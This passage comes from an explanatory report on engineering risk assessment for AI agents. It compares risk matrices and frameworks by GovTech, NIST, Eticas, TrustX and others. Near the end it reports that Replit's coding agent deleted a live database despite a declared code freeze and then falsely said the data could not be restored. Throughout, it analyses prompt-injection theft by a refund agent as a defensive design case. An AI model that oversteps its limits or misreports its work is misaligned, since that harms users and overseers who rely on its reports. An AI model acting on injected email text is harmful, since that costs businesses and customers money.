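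Agreement on ratings matters most in the middle of a risk register's scale. The retailer's staff don't need a panel to see that leaking every customer's address would be severe. A theft of 190 euros or a refused claim for 60 euros is harder to rate, and such cases are likely to fall near the threshold for treatment.

The experts' severity rankings are also less precise than they look. The five highest-rated risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the definitions of the severity levels could move individual risks above or below 10%. A team can know far more about its own refund agent than experts can know about these risks to whole societies.

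People who agree that a subject is serious can still disagree about how an AI system should handle it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The mean deviation was 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for attention deficit disorder, a modest but statistically significant gap. The paper suggests that the experts differed in how much risk they tolerated and how directive they wanted responses to be. A design team faces the same kind of disagreement when it decides whether the agent should refuse a doubtful claim, ask a question about it or pass it to staff.

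### Ranks are not quantities

Even if every assessor gave the same ratings, multiplying them would be a problem. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that ratings from one to five form an ordinal scale, like places in a race, which show the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Multiplication needs quantities with meaningful ratios, such as weights, probabilities or sums of money.

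Multiplying likelihood by severity can rank the same risks differently depending on which numbers label the levels. The numbers 1 to 5 only show the order of the levels, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would work just as well. For example, one risk might have the highest likelihood and the lowest severity, and another the third-lowest likelihood and the second-lowest severity. With the usual labels, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the second risk ranks higher. With the other labels, they are 16 × 1 = 16 and 4 × 2 = 8, so the first risk ranks higher.

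Now suppose the retailer defines its scales properly. Likelihood is the chance of at least one event in a year, with bands of up to 1%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 100%. Severity is the loss per event, with bands of up to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 euros, and a fifth band above that. Two of the refund agent's risks, with invented figures, then look like this:

| | Faulty update pays a batch of refunds twice | Attacker steals the payment credentials |
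|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 12% | 9% |
| Loss | 1,200 euros | 90,000 euros |
| Expected loss per year | 144 euros | 8,100 euros |
| Likelihood rating | 3 | 2 |
| Severity rating | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 9 | 8 |

Both scores are above six, but a team with time for only one risk would start with the update, even though the theft's expected loss is 56 times as large. The ratings put the two in the wrong order mainly because each step up the severity scale multiplies the loss by ten but adds only one to the rating. Figures near the edges of the bands exaggerate the gap, but the order is still wrong in the middle of the bands (using geometric means), where the expected loss is about 550 euros for the update and 1,000 euros for the theft.

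If every step on both scales represented an increase by the same factor, adding the ratings would work better than multiplying them, because log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss). In this example both sums are six, so adding at least doesn't reverse the order of the risks. But it can't recover the differences lost within each band. The cell containing the credential theft covers expected losses from 100 to 10,000 euros.

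The same scales also understate the harm to customers whose claims are refused. A refused claim for 60 euros has a severity of 1, so even with the highest likelihood it scores only 5, and the retailer leaves the risk untreated. At 100 such refusals a month, customers lose 72,000 euros a year.

Krisper borrows a similar example, about a US military standard, from earlier work by Cox. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard's matrix rates the first as medium risk and the second as high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper raises the same objection to multiplying three ratings together in FMEA.

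### What Cox showed

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high, often shown as green, yellow or red. Matrices avoid explicit multiplication but have most of the same problems. Cox (2008) analyzed them mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can put very different risks in the same category and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

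Cox's most alarming result is that a risk matrix can be worse than guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that severe events are rare and frequent ones mild. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes the argument. In a two-by-two matrix, a risk is low if both values are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Cox then assumes that frequency equals a constant minus severity.

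In this example, both scales run from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5, and each risk's severity and frequency add up to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, and its true size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, but its true size is only 0.035. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so a team that used the matrix to pick the larger of the two would always be wrong, whereas picking at random would be right half the time.

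Could a better choice of colours solve this? Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through Cox's answer. Cox sets three conditions:

- Every red risk must be larger than every green one.
- A gradual rise in likelihood and severity must not jump from green to red without passing through yellow.
- Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the extremes.

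Only one 3×3 matrix with three colours meets these conditions. Its top right cell is red, its left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. The proof uses the fact that points of equal risk lie on a curve (likelihood × severity = constant), while the cells have straight edges, so the curves always cut across the cells.

In the only 3×3 matrix that satisfies Cox's rules, a risk of the highest severity is green if its likelihood is in the lowest third. Its true size can be as much as 0.33, while some yellow risks are only 0.11. The credential theft could therefore be rated green. The military standard avoids this by rating a catastrophic but improbable hazard as medium. That seems prudent, but it breaks Cox's rules. Designers must choose between consistent colours and a warning about rare disasters.

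### The case for triage

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but argue for using matrices less ambitiously. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for quickly seeing the most significant issues, so that senior managers aren't swamped with minor ones. It also suggests them for a first look at new concerns after an incident or a proposed design change. This is reasonable when someone has to sort a long list of risks quickly.

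Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much Cox's problem matters using real data on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The data met Cox's condition, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. Even so, the matrix put the actual infections in the right broad order, with every medium risk larger than every low one. Some risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Wrong orderings appeared only when the researchers added artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data.

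The researchers conclude that the problem is real but was limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it. The test was fairly undemanding. None of the 12 infections fell in the high or very high categories, so it couldn't show how the matrix performs where mistakes do the most harm. The researchers also set the severity figures by their own judgement, with one round number per category, which favours a matrix that uses the same categories.

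Disagreement between raters is a problem for triage too. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard that lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of risk matrices. They would still keep the exercise because it gets staff to talk about what could go wrong, but a team could have the same conversation without calculating scores.

Krisper would give up matrices altogether. In the quantitative method he prefers, assessors estimate a range for each factor, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges. The resulting curve shows how likely the total loss is to exceed any given amount. Managers compare this curve with what they are willing to lose.

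Nobody at the retailer knows whether the chance of credential theft is 9%, but rough ranges can be enough to compare the risks. If the chance of theft is between 1% and 10%, the expected loss is between 900 and 9,000 euros. If the chance of a double payment is between 10% and 30%, the expected loss is between 120 and 360 euros. Theft is the larger risk across both ranges, although the ratings placed it below the double payment.

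Expected loss suits money better than unfair treatment. The retailer can count refused customers and what they lost, but it has no set way to weigh a euro of its own losses against a customer refused for writing badly. Expected loss also leaves out the cost of the remedy, which is why Cox found that the categories in a matrix can't guide spending on controls. A small risk that takes an hour to remove may be worth removing before a large one that takes a year.

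### A language model in four jobs

Simons and Broniatowski tested whether the work that NIST's AI framework calls for leads to decisions and corrections. They had the language model GPT-5.5 play employees of a lender, gave it the framework and asked it to deal with a problem.

The model played an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager or a system owner. The lender's AI was either a conventional model that scores loan applications or a language-model assistant for the staff who assess them. The problem was a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who had come to rely too much on the system. Five responses for each of the 24 combinations made 120 in total. A language model then scored each response against a rubric.

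The rubric separates local activity, governance value and risk reduction, which reports on AI governance often conflate. If the retailer's system owner produced a weekly chart of refusals by language, that would be local activity. The chart would have what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value if it reached somebody with the authority to act, such as the head of customer service, and a decision came back to the people who must carry it out. Risk reduction also requires a specific mechanism that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as sending doubtful claims to staff.

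They also scored "structural fit", meaning that the framework applies to what causes the risk. A framework fits only if the system has a stable purpose, people use it roughly as intended, and the organisation can see and correct the sources of harm.

All 120 responses turned the framework into sensible local activity. In an adoption survey, they would probably all count as users of it. The later steps were harder:

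| Role | Responses with governance value |
|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

| Result | Scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Full structural fit | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Governance value was about equally common for the scoring model and the assistant, but it led to plausible risk reduction less often with the assistant. Simons and Broniatowski explain that a scoring model has familiar points of control, such as thresholds and error rates. An assistant can influence what staff notice and how they justify a decision, so its effects are spread through their work. When staff relied too much on the assistant, the simulated employees could see the problem but had no way to correct it.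 Of the 20 responses, 16 had full structural fit, but none reached plausible risk reduction.

### How much the simulation can show

No people took part, and Simons and Broniatowski don't present the results as a prediction of what real employees would do. The more serious question is how much the prompts and rubric determined the results.

A response got full marks only if it connected the work to authority, which an executive has by definition. One part of the rubric covers how well work moves through the organisation, and its overall score is the lowest of four component scores, so an otherwise excellent response gets a low score if it lacks a link to a decision-maker. A system owner who followed the assigned role closely would therefore tend to score badly. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the gap between 30 and 3 reflects the structure of authority and doesn't mean that executives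 reason better. Three of their measures, including governance value, have the same counts as one another for every role, and they advise against treating these as separate findings.

The contrast between the two systems has a similar weakness. The study describes the assistant as a tool whose risks arise from how staff work, and then includes a question about whether those risks stay within the organisation's control. That description probably accounts for some of the difference between 60 and 33.

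The study also had no comparison group. Every response used NIST's text, so we can't tell whether the executives would have done equally well with a different framework or none at all. This makes the study weak evidence about NIST's document in particular. A version that gave half of the simulated employees a more concrete text would have cost little to run and been much more informative.

The very small p-values in the paper show only that the differences between prompts are unlikely to be chance variation in one model's output, so they don't resolve any of these problems. A model also produced the scores, and Simons and Broniatowski list multiple raters and human teams among the next steps. A second scorer seems essential given the kappas that Wang and colleagues reported.

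Among the less predictable results, 12 of the 30 responses from line executives fell short on governance value, even though that role has considerable authority. The overall results also match what developers at IBM reported about risks they could see but didn't own. The study is best read as a hypothesis, though it also provides a useful checklist. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST link each activity in its guidance to the decision it should improve, the person who interprets the result, the authority needed to act, and the available corrections. The retailer could add these four items as columns in its risk register in an afternoon.

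### Ratings and design decisions

A risk rating can contribute little to a design decision. Separating the model that reads emails from the payment tool cut thefts through the refund agent nearly twentyfold, but the retailer's scale, like the broad bands in the section on hazard analysis, is too coarse to show the difference. Both versions get five for likelihood and two for severity, so an engineer who relied on the score of ten would see no reason to make the change.

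The team can use the ratings for a first sort and then put them aside. To compare designs, it needs figures that change when the design changes, such as the number of wrong payments in a test with 300 injected emails or the share of valid claims refused in each group of customers.

Disagreement between raters can still be useful if the team records it before averaging the ratings. Two engineers could rate each risk separately and compare their reasons wherever they differ by two points or more. If one gives prompt injection a 1 and the other a 3, the first may be assuming that the model can't reach the payment tool, which they can check in the code.

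## Frameworks that link risks to components and controls

The retailer's engineers can't tell from a score of ten for prompt injection which part of the refund agent to change. Since 2025, several groups have published frameworks that link each risk to a part of the system and to controls for that risk. These frameworks give engineers more guidance for building systems than the general standards do, but hardly anyone has tested whether systems built with them fail less often.

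### How GovTech's framework builds a risk

One of the most detailed is the Agentic Risk and Capability framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) explain in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that it is for central teams that oversee an organisation's many agents and can't keep doing a custom assessment of each.

Every risk in the framework has three parts:

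- The element is where the risk arises. It can be a component of one agent (the model, its tools, instructions or memory), a feature of the overall design (such as access controls or monitoring), or a capability, meaning something the system can do by itself, such as run code or make payments.
- The failure mode is how things go wrong. The agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
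- The hazard is the resulting harm, such as a data breach or a biased decision. ISO/IEC use the same word for the source of a harm, so a retailer that works with both documents has to keep the two meanings apart.

The white-text attack on the refund agent combines the capability to make business transactions, manipulation by an outsider, and fraud.

Capabilities are the framework's main new idea. Khoo and colleagues argue that controls for individual tools would be too detailed and would soon go out of date, because many tools do the same job and some can do many different jobs. If the retailer changes its payment provider, the agent still makes business transactions, so the same controls apply. Khoo and colleagues also expect people without technical training to understand risks more easily when the risks are tied to actions.

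The published draft register contains 46 risks, each backed by a real case or an academic study. Every risk has controls at one or more of three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as they stand and should adopt or adapt those at Level 1. Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems.

To use the register, developers declare what their agent can do, which determines the applicable risks. They rate each risk's impact and likelihood from one to five. A risk counts as relevant only if both ratings reach a minimum that the organisation has set. The developers then adopt the controls for the relevant risks.

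### Two worked cases

Khoo and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical agents. One researches a topic on the web and writes a report. The other builds web apps for people who can't program and deploys the apps to a test server.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
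| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Resulting controls | 17 | Not stated |

They attribute the coding agent's higher number of relevant risks partly to its lower threshold. But the research agent's ratings, listed in an appendix, give nine relevant risks under either agent's threshold. Every risk with an impact of at least three has a likelihood of either at least four or at most two, so a minimum likelihood of three adds no risks.

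The reverse check isn't possible because the paper has no such appendix for the coding agent. The only risk it rates in full for that agent is the deletion of files or database tables, which scores three for impact and four for likelihood and would pass either threshold. The difference between the two agents therefore probably comes mostly from their capabilities, as the framework intends, and from how severely Khoo and colleagues rated those capabilities.

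The published numbers are inconsistent, however. The appendix has 28 entries for the research agent, not 38, and only three of its nine relevant risks are among the ten named in the main text. Two of those ten are numbered 53 and 54, but the register stops at 46. The coding agent has more applicable risks than the whole register contains. Counting from the published register gives 28 risks for the research agent and 37 for the coding agent. Khoo and colleagues may have shortened the register after writing the cases. These inconsistencies don't invalidate the method, but readers can't trace how ten risks led to 17 controls.

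### The refund agent under GovTech's framework

The refund agent has six of the framework's 13 capabilities. It converses in ordinary language, chooses between tools, sends official messages to customers, makes business transactions, uses the payment provider's API and queries a database. The risks linked to these capabilities, plus those that apply to every agent, make up 34 of the framework's 46 risks.

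A detailed register can't help a team whose ratings screen out an important risk. The retailer's assessors gave prompt injection a severity of only two, based on a single theft. Both worked cases require an impact of at least three, so with either threshold the retailer would drop the risk and its controls. If the assessors rated a year's losses instead, the estimated 59 thefts would cost up to 11,800 euros, a four on the retailer's scale.

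Suppose the retailer keeps the risk. The register then offers these controls:

| Decision | Controls in the register (level) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What each tool may do | Minimum permissions for access tokens (0); the agent proposes transactions and a separate controller executes them (1) | Settles who executes payments, raises what the controller accepts |
| 2. Whether email text can influence payments | Markers around untrusted text (0); a separate model that extracts the required fields (2) | Settles most of it, but only at Level 2 |
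| 3. When a person must approve | Confirmation of high-impact or irreversible actions (0) and of any business transaction (1) | Settles that someone confirms, raises who and when |
| 4. What goes into the log | All model inputs and outputs (0); every tool call with its details (1) | Settles most of the contents |
| 5. How to undo an action | Recoverable versions of stored files (0) | Leaves out payments |
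| 6. What the system can reach on the network | Internet access is a capability to declare | Raises |

None of the general standards or impact assessments in the earlier sections settles as many of the six decisions. The separate transaction controller is the most valuable entry, since it puts ordinary code between the model and the payment. The engineers still have to specify that this code takes the amount and destination from the order record, because a controller that executes whatever the model proposes would satisfy the wording and still pay the fraudster.

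The levels are less helpful on the second decision. The mandatory control puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data, but a cleverly written email may override that instruction. The model that extracts fields closely resembles the quarantined model in the first section, yet it is only a recommendation for high-risk systems. A team that stopped after Levels 0 and 1 would adopt the weaker defence and skip the stronger one. This order reverses the ISO/IEC ranking, which puts safer design first.

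One approval control requires "explicit user confirmation" before any business transaction. This makes sense for a shopping agent, whose user is spending their own money. But the refund agent's user is the customer, and a fraudster would confirm a payment to themselves. If the retailer takes "user" to mean its staff, staff would have to confirm every refund. Organisations may adapt Level 1 controls, so the retailer could keep its 200-euro limit, but the register doesn't include a limit or a way to choose one.

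The log is more complete and lacks only two of the items the first section called for, the approver's name and the retention period. The model reads the company's refund policy as part of its input, so logging every input also records which version of the policy applied.

For official communication, the framework also recommends limiting messages to standard processes with predefined templates, a useful control that would make the retailer less likely to promise refunds its policy doesn't allow. The framework covers the wrongful refusals much less. It lists biased decisions among its hazards, but no risk in the register is specifically about them. The closest is the risk that a model isn't capable or reliable enough, and the controls for it include comparing several models before deployment. A team could do that comparison using only well-written emails, so it might not find the wrongful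 refusals.

The register also doesn't include a pass criterion for any control. It links the retailer's risks to components and controls, but the engineers have to write the tests themselves.

### Scoring files instead of opinions

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) aims to remove personal judgement from most of the process. An assessor looks for evidence of each control in specified files of a software project and scores it from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A program then calculates how feasible each attack technique in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue would be.

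ATLAS lists mitigations for its techniques. Huang and colleagues connect each mitigation to mandatory controls, which nothing else can replace, and compensating controls, of which one good one is enough:

mitigation strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

For example, suppose a mitigation's mandatory control, access control, scores 2, and its compensating controls, rate limits and abuse detection, score 1 and 0. The mitigation's strength is min(2, 1) = 1.

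Each technique has core and optional mitigations, and its feasibility score reflects whether an attacker could carry it out, not how often anyone will try. The score is 3, the highest, if any core mitigation has a strength of 0. It is 0 only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

A solver checked 302 properties of these rules across all possible scores and found no violations. One is that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. This is an advantage over risk matrices, which can put risks in the wrong order, but the check proves only that the calculation is consistent. The study doesn't test whether a technique with a feasibility of 3 succeeds more often than one with a 1.

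### Five projects and two assessors

Huang and colleagues applied the method to five open-source projects. They scored only 15 of their 62 controls because public repositories seldom contain evidence for the others. The program evaluated 54 techniques, and they gave each an impact of 2 because a repository doesn't show how people use the software. The summary index multiplies each technique's feasibility by its impact and adds the results. Feasibility can be at most 3, so the worst possible total is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

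They then raised up to eight controls per project to the top score on paper and ran the calculation again.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at highest feasibility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe (runs models as a service) | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 |
| vLLM (runs language models) | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 |
| Ultralytics (image recognition) | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 |
| TorchServe (runs models as a service) | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 |
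| Cassava example (demonstration project) | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 |

KServe's index fell by 14 because seven techniques went from a feasibility of 1 to 0. The 19 most feasible techniques kept the same scores, and the worst case was unchanged in all five projects. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so the retailer should check the last column before relying on a lower total. Huang and colleagues make the same point about controls that the improvements didn't affect, and treat the index as a secondary summary.

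They also modified copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic list of software components and an automatic security scan of the code. The score for one technique in each project fell from 1 to 0, which would lower KServe's index from 198 to 196. Engineering work does change the scores, but these two useful controls changed them very little.

The rules for combining controls affected scores much more than the improvements did. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 before and after the improvements. Making every control mandatory moved KServe's index by 126 points, nine times as much as the improvements did. An organisation that buys such an assessment should therefore ask who wrote the rules before comparing its score with others.

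To test whether different people would give the same control scores, a second assessor rescored KServe and vLLM. The two assessors agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores and were within one point on 96.7%. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the formula penalises larger gaps. Both values are far higher than those near 0.1 for imagined harms in the study by Wang and colleagues.

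The detailed scores are less reassuring, because the assessors agreed exactly on only seven of 15 controls for KServe. Half of all their exact agreements were zeros, where neither had found adequate evidence of a control. In seven of the 12 disagreements overall, one assessor gave a zero and the other didn't. The rules are most sensitive to these differences because a single zero can raise a technique to the highest feasibility. Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results, but they don't report an index calculated from the second assessor's scores.

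The evidence can be weak. Assessors are supposed to rely on inspectable records instead of narrative statements, but the files that are accepted as evidence of access control are a project's introduction, security notes and documentation, so a developer could raise that score by writing a paragraph. The retailer would also learn little about its worst problem, since none of the 15 controls covers whether the model that reads emails can call the payment tool. None of the five projects is an agent like the retailer's.

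### From a catalogue to a test

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and criticize almost all of them for only listing risks. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, one of the best known, sorts risks by stage of the life cycle.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) point out that taxonomies offer little help in working out which risks apply to a particular use. A false sentence in a summary of a film review may not matter, but in a summary of a legal contract it might. They propose mapping each risk to the part of the system that contributes to it and to the stage of development when someone can assess it. At the retailer, the developer who connects the payment tool would then assess that tool while the details are fresh, and nobody would have to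 fill in a questionnaire about the whole system from memory.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit company Eticas, supply the link that GovTech's register lacks by connecting one risk, the leaking of personal data, to a graded test. In published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, the model revealed email addresses from its context in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Their scale converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the highest severity determines the grade. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden how quickly leaks increased as examples were added.

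The highest severity for this kind of leak starts at 60% of trials, but a refund agent that gave away strangers' addresses in 10% of attempts would already be unusable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept that a single leak may justify a higher severity where regulation is strict. They publish the thresholds for their worked example but keep most of the others private, so the retailer would have to set its own or hire an auditor.

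### Tiers and owners

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers, each with its own controls. (GovTech's framework has the same abbreviation.) Assessors score each agent from one to three on 12 dimensions, including autonomy, system reach and reversibility. A three on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, even if its other scores are low.

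One of the sample agents executes purchases, payments and claims, much like the refund agent. Liu and colleagues give it a one for action authority and place it in the middle tier. But their rubric reserves a one for agents that only read or advise, and assigns a three for "full transaction execution authority". By that wording, the sample agent belongs in the top tier. The middle tier includes controls such as an off switch, and the top tier adds outside validation and possibly board approval, so a single score could determine whether the retailer's board has to approve the agent. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation.

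They also consider the objection that their rule is too strict and could discourage useful products, and answer that an early warning lets developers build safeguards in time. The refund agent shows a different weakness. Its redesigned version still executes payments, so it stays in the top tier with the first version, even though the engineers made theft much harder. The tier reflects what an agent is allowed to do, which helps a company decide which agents to review first but not which design to choose.

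Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, connects risks to people. Engineering managers usually assign an owner to each component, but some failures arise between components. Iyer wants every such "surface" to have an owner, a trigger that detects trouble and someone with authority to contain it. For the refund agent, this could mean:

| Surface | Owner | Trigger | Authority |
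|---|---|---|---|
| What the payment tool should do | The developer who maintains it | A payment differs from the order record | Disable the tool |
| The agent's chain of actions | The owner of the agent | The agent looks up one customer's order and replies to another | Stop the run |
| The handover to accounts and stock systems | Both teams jointly | The mix of refund reasons shifts suddenly | Restore the old model and correct the records |

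The second row would catch the address theft from the earlier sections. The third covers errors that remain in other systems after a model is rolled back, which the other frameworks mostly miss. If the model starts to misclassify claims, going back to the previous version fixes the model but doesn't correct the stock system, which has already recorded hundreds of intact parcels as damaged.

Iyer supports the scheme with a calculation rather than observations of teams. In the model, five failure scenarios are poorly covered in teams that build agents, and none are in the other two types of team. That result assumes that teams building agents have no named owners for the three surfaces. When Iyer gives them owners, all five gaps disappear. Iyer acknowledges this, but the main claim still depends on whether real teams lack these owners. A panel of three engineering managers recognised the scheme's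 categories and scenarios in 90 of 94 ratings, which suggests that they are realistic but doesn't show how common the gaps are.

### Government guidance for agents

Singapore's broader guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, dates from 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, gives making a payment as an example of how agents can change their surroundings and cause harm by mistake or without authorisation.

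According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, an organisation first decides whether an agent suits the task. The retailer might choose the web form instead at this point. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* says the organisation then limits the agent's access to tools and systems, sets checkpoints that require human approval, tests the agent, restricts it to approved services, and informs and trains its users. The restriction to approved services would settle the question of the refund agent's network access, which GovTech's register only raises.

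Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that the country's general framework refers readers to GovTech's for sample controls. A manager can read the general framework and an engineer can work from GovTech's, which is the kind of connectedness that Xia and colleagues found missing in 2022.

NIST is planning something similar for security, using overlays on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls with supporting guidance. The plan covers five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

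Engineers can't use NIST's overlays for AI agents yet because they are still proposals. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* records the project's change of name on 20 October 2026, but the only overlay it offers for review is an annotated outline from January, for predictive AI. Once the agent overlays exist, they could be especially useful to companies that already follow SP 800-53, since their engineers would get additions to a list of controls they already know.

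### No measured drop in failures

None of these frameworks comes with evidence that systems built with it fail less often in use.

| Framework | What it links to risks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| GovTech (Khoo and colleagues) | Components, capabilities and controls | Two hypothetical agents |
| Huang and colleagues | Attack techniques and evidence in files | Five real projects, mostly with improvements on paper |
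| Eticas (Galdon Clavell and colleagues) | Tests and thresholds | One risk, with published benchmark results |
| TrustX (Liu and colleagues) | Tiers of controls | Illustrative scores for seven types of agent |
| Iyer | Owners, triggers and authority | A calculation and three managers |
| NIST's overlays | Security controls for a type of system | Agent overlays not yet written |

In nearly every row, the framework's designers also applied it. They know what each entry means and which answer it should produce, so their examples can't show how a developer would apply the same text. The mismatches in GovTech's cases and the sample payment agent in TrustX suggest that even the designers find it hard to apply their frameworks consistently.

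The controls can still be useful. A transaction controller that ignores account numbers in emails will stop that form of theft, whichever document recommended the control, and anyone can verify this with a dummy payment service. It is unclear whether a framework leads teams to the right controls. GovTech's register contains both the markers and the separate reading model, and nobody has observed which of them developers choose.

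A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether GovTech's register reduces thefts and how many honest customers wait longer because of it. Researchers could give the first version of the refund agent to 20 pairs of developers, give the register to half of the pairs, and send every finished system the same 300 injected emails and the same set of honest claims.

### What detail costs

Detailed lists go out of date. The controls in GovTech's paper are numbered up to 88, while LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* counts 108 in the December 2025 version. In the conference version of their paper, Khoo and colleagues refer readers to a website for the register, which makes it easier to update. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that Singapore's general framework had reached version 1.5 by June 2026, and counts 18 risks and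 94 controls in it.

Users have to notice each revision and work out what changed. Comparing an old register with a new one might take a retailer with two developers a day. Huang and colleagues fix the version of ATLAS for each assessment so that others can reproduce the result. This is sensible for an audit, but the score then excludes any technique added later. Users can limit the work by recording which controls depend on current attacks, such as a filter trained on known injections, and reviewing those most often.

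Lists also handle combinations of risks badly. GovTech's register places prompt injection through files or data under data management, and unauthorised payments under business transactions. An assessor who rates only the prompt injection entry may overlook that the same agent can make payments. Khoo and colleagues recognise risks from combined capabilities but leave them to the assessment of residual risk, after the team has chosen its controls.

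Listing every combination in advance isn't practical, since 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and many more groups of three. The refund agent's six capabilities form only 15 pairs, which its developers could go through in an hour. For each pair, they would ask what a stranger could achieve if the second capability used the output of the first. For example, a stranger could steal money if the agent can read data and make payments, or get the stolen address if it can read data and send official messages.

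More specific lists are easier to tick off. GovTech suggests that developers declare capabilities, risks and controls on simple forms, and that a central team validate and audit the answers. *ARCvisor* (2025) describes a tool for applying the framework and deliberately keeps human decisions in the process so that people remain accountable. The retailer has no central team, so the developer who fills in the form may be the only person who reads it.

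That developer could truthfully tick "input guardrails to detect prompt injection" after installing a free filter, and "require human approval" after adding a button that tired staff press 200 times a day. A company with strong controls would tick the same two boxes. A column for test results would show the difference, because the developer would have to record how many of the 300 injected emails got through the filter.

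## What incidents and records from running systems show

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from systems that failed in use or that a company stopped in time. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to determine which engineering decision mattered, which framework requirement covered it, and whether meeting that requirement would have changed what the engineer built.

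### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and had repeated this to the agent several times. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that there was no way to restore the data. (Lemkin restored it.)

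Replit's agent had permission to delete live data while it was still writing and testing code, and the code freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising to separate development databases from live ones automatically, make restoration easier, and add a mode in which the agent can plan without changing code.

NIST had published its AI framework two and a half years earlier. A team could have met Map 4.2, on documenting the controls for each component, by writing "coding agent: instructed not to change live data". Manage 2.4 calls for a way to deactivate the system, which would do little to stop a deletion that takes a second. The 2022 edition of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is more relevant because its controls include separating development, test and production environments. An engineer who applied that control would have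 given the agent a separate copy of the database to work on.

So a specific enough requirement existed, but in a document that isn't about AI. That looks more like a lack of connectedness, in Xia and colleagues' sense, than a lack of detailed standards. GovTech's register now cites the Replit case, so the case can't be used to test the register.

### A connection nobody knew about

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. In the tests that went wrong, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the practice environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding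 between the two companies. Neither knew about the connection until July 2026.

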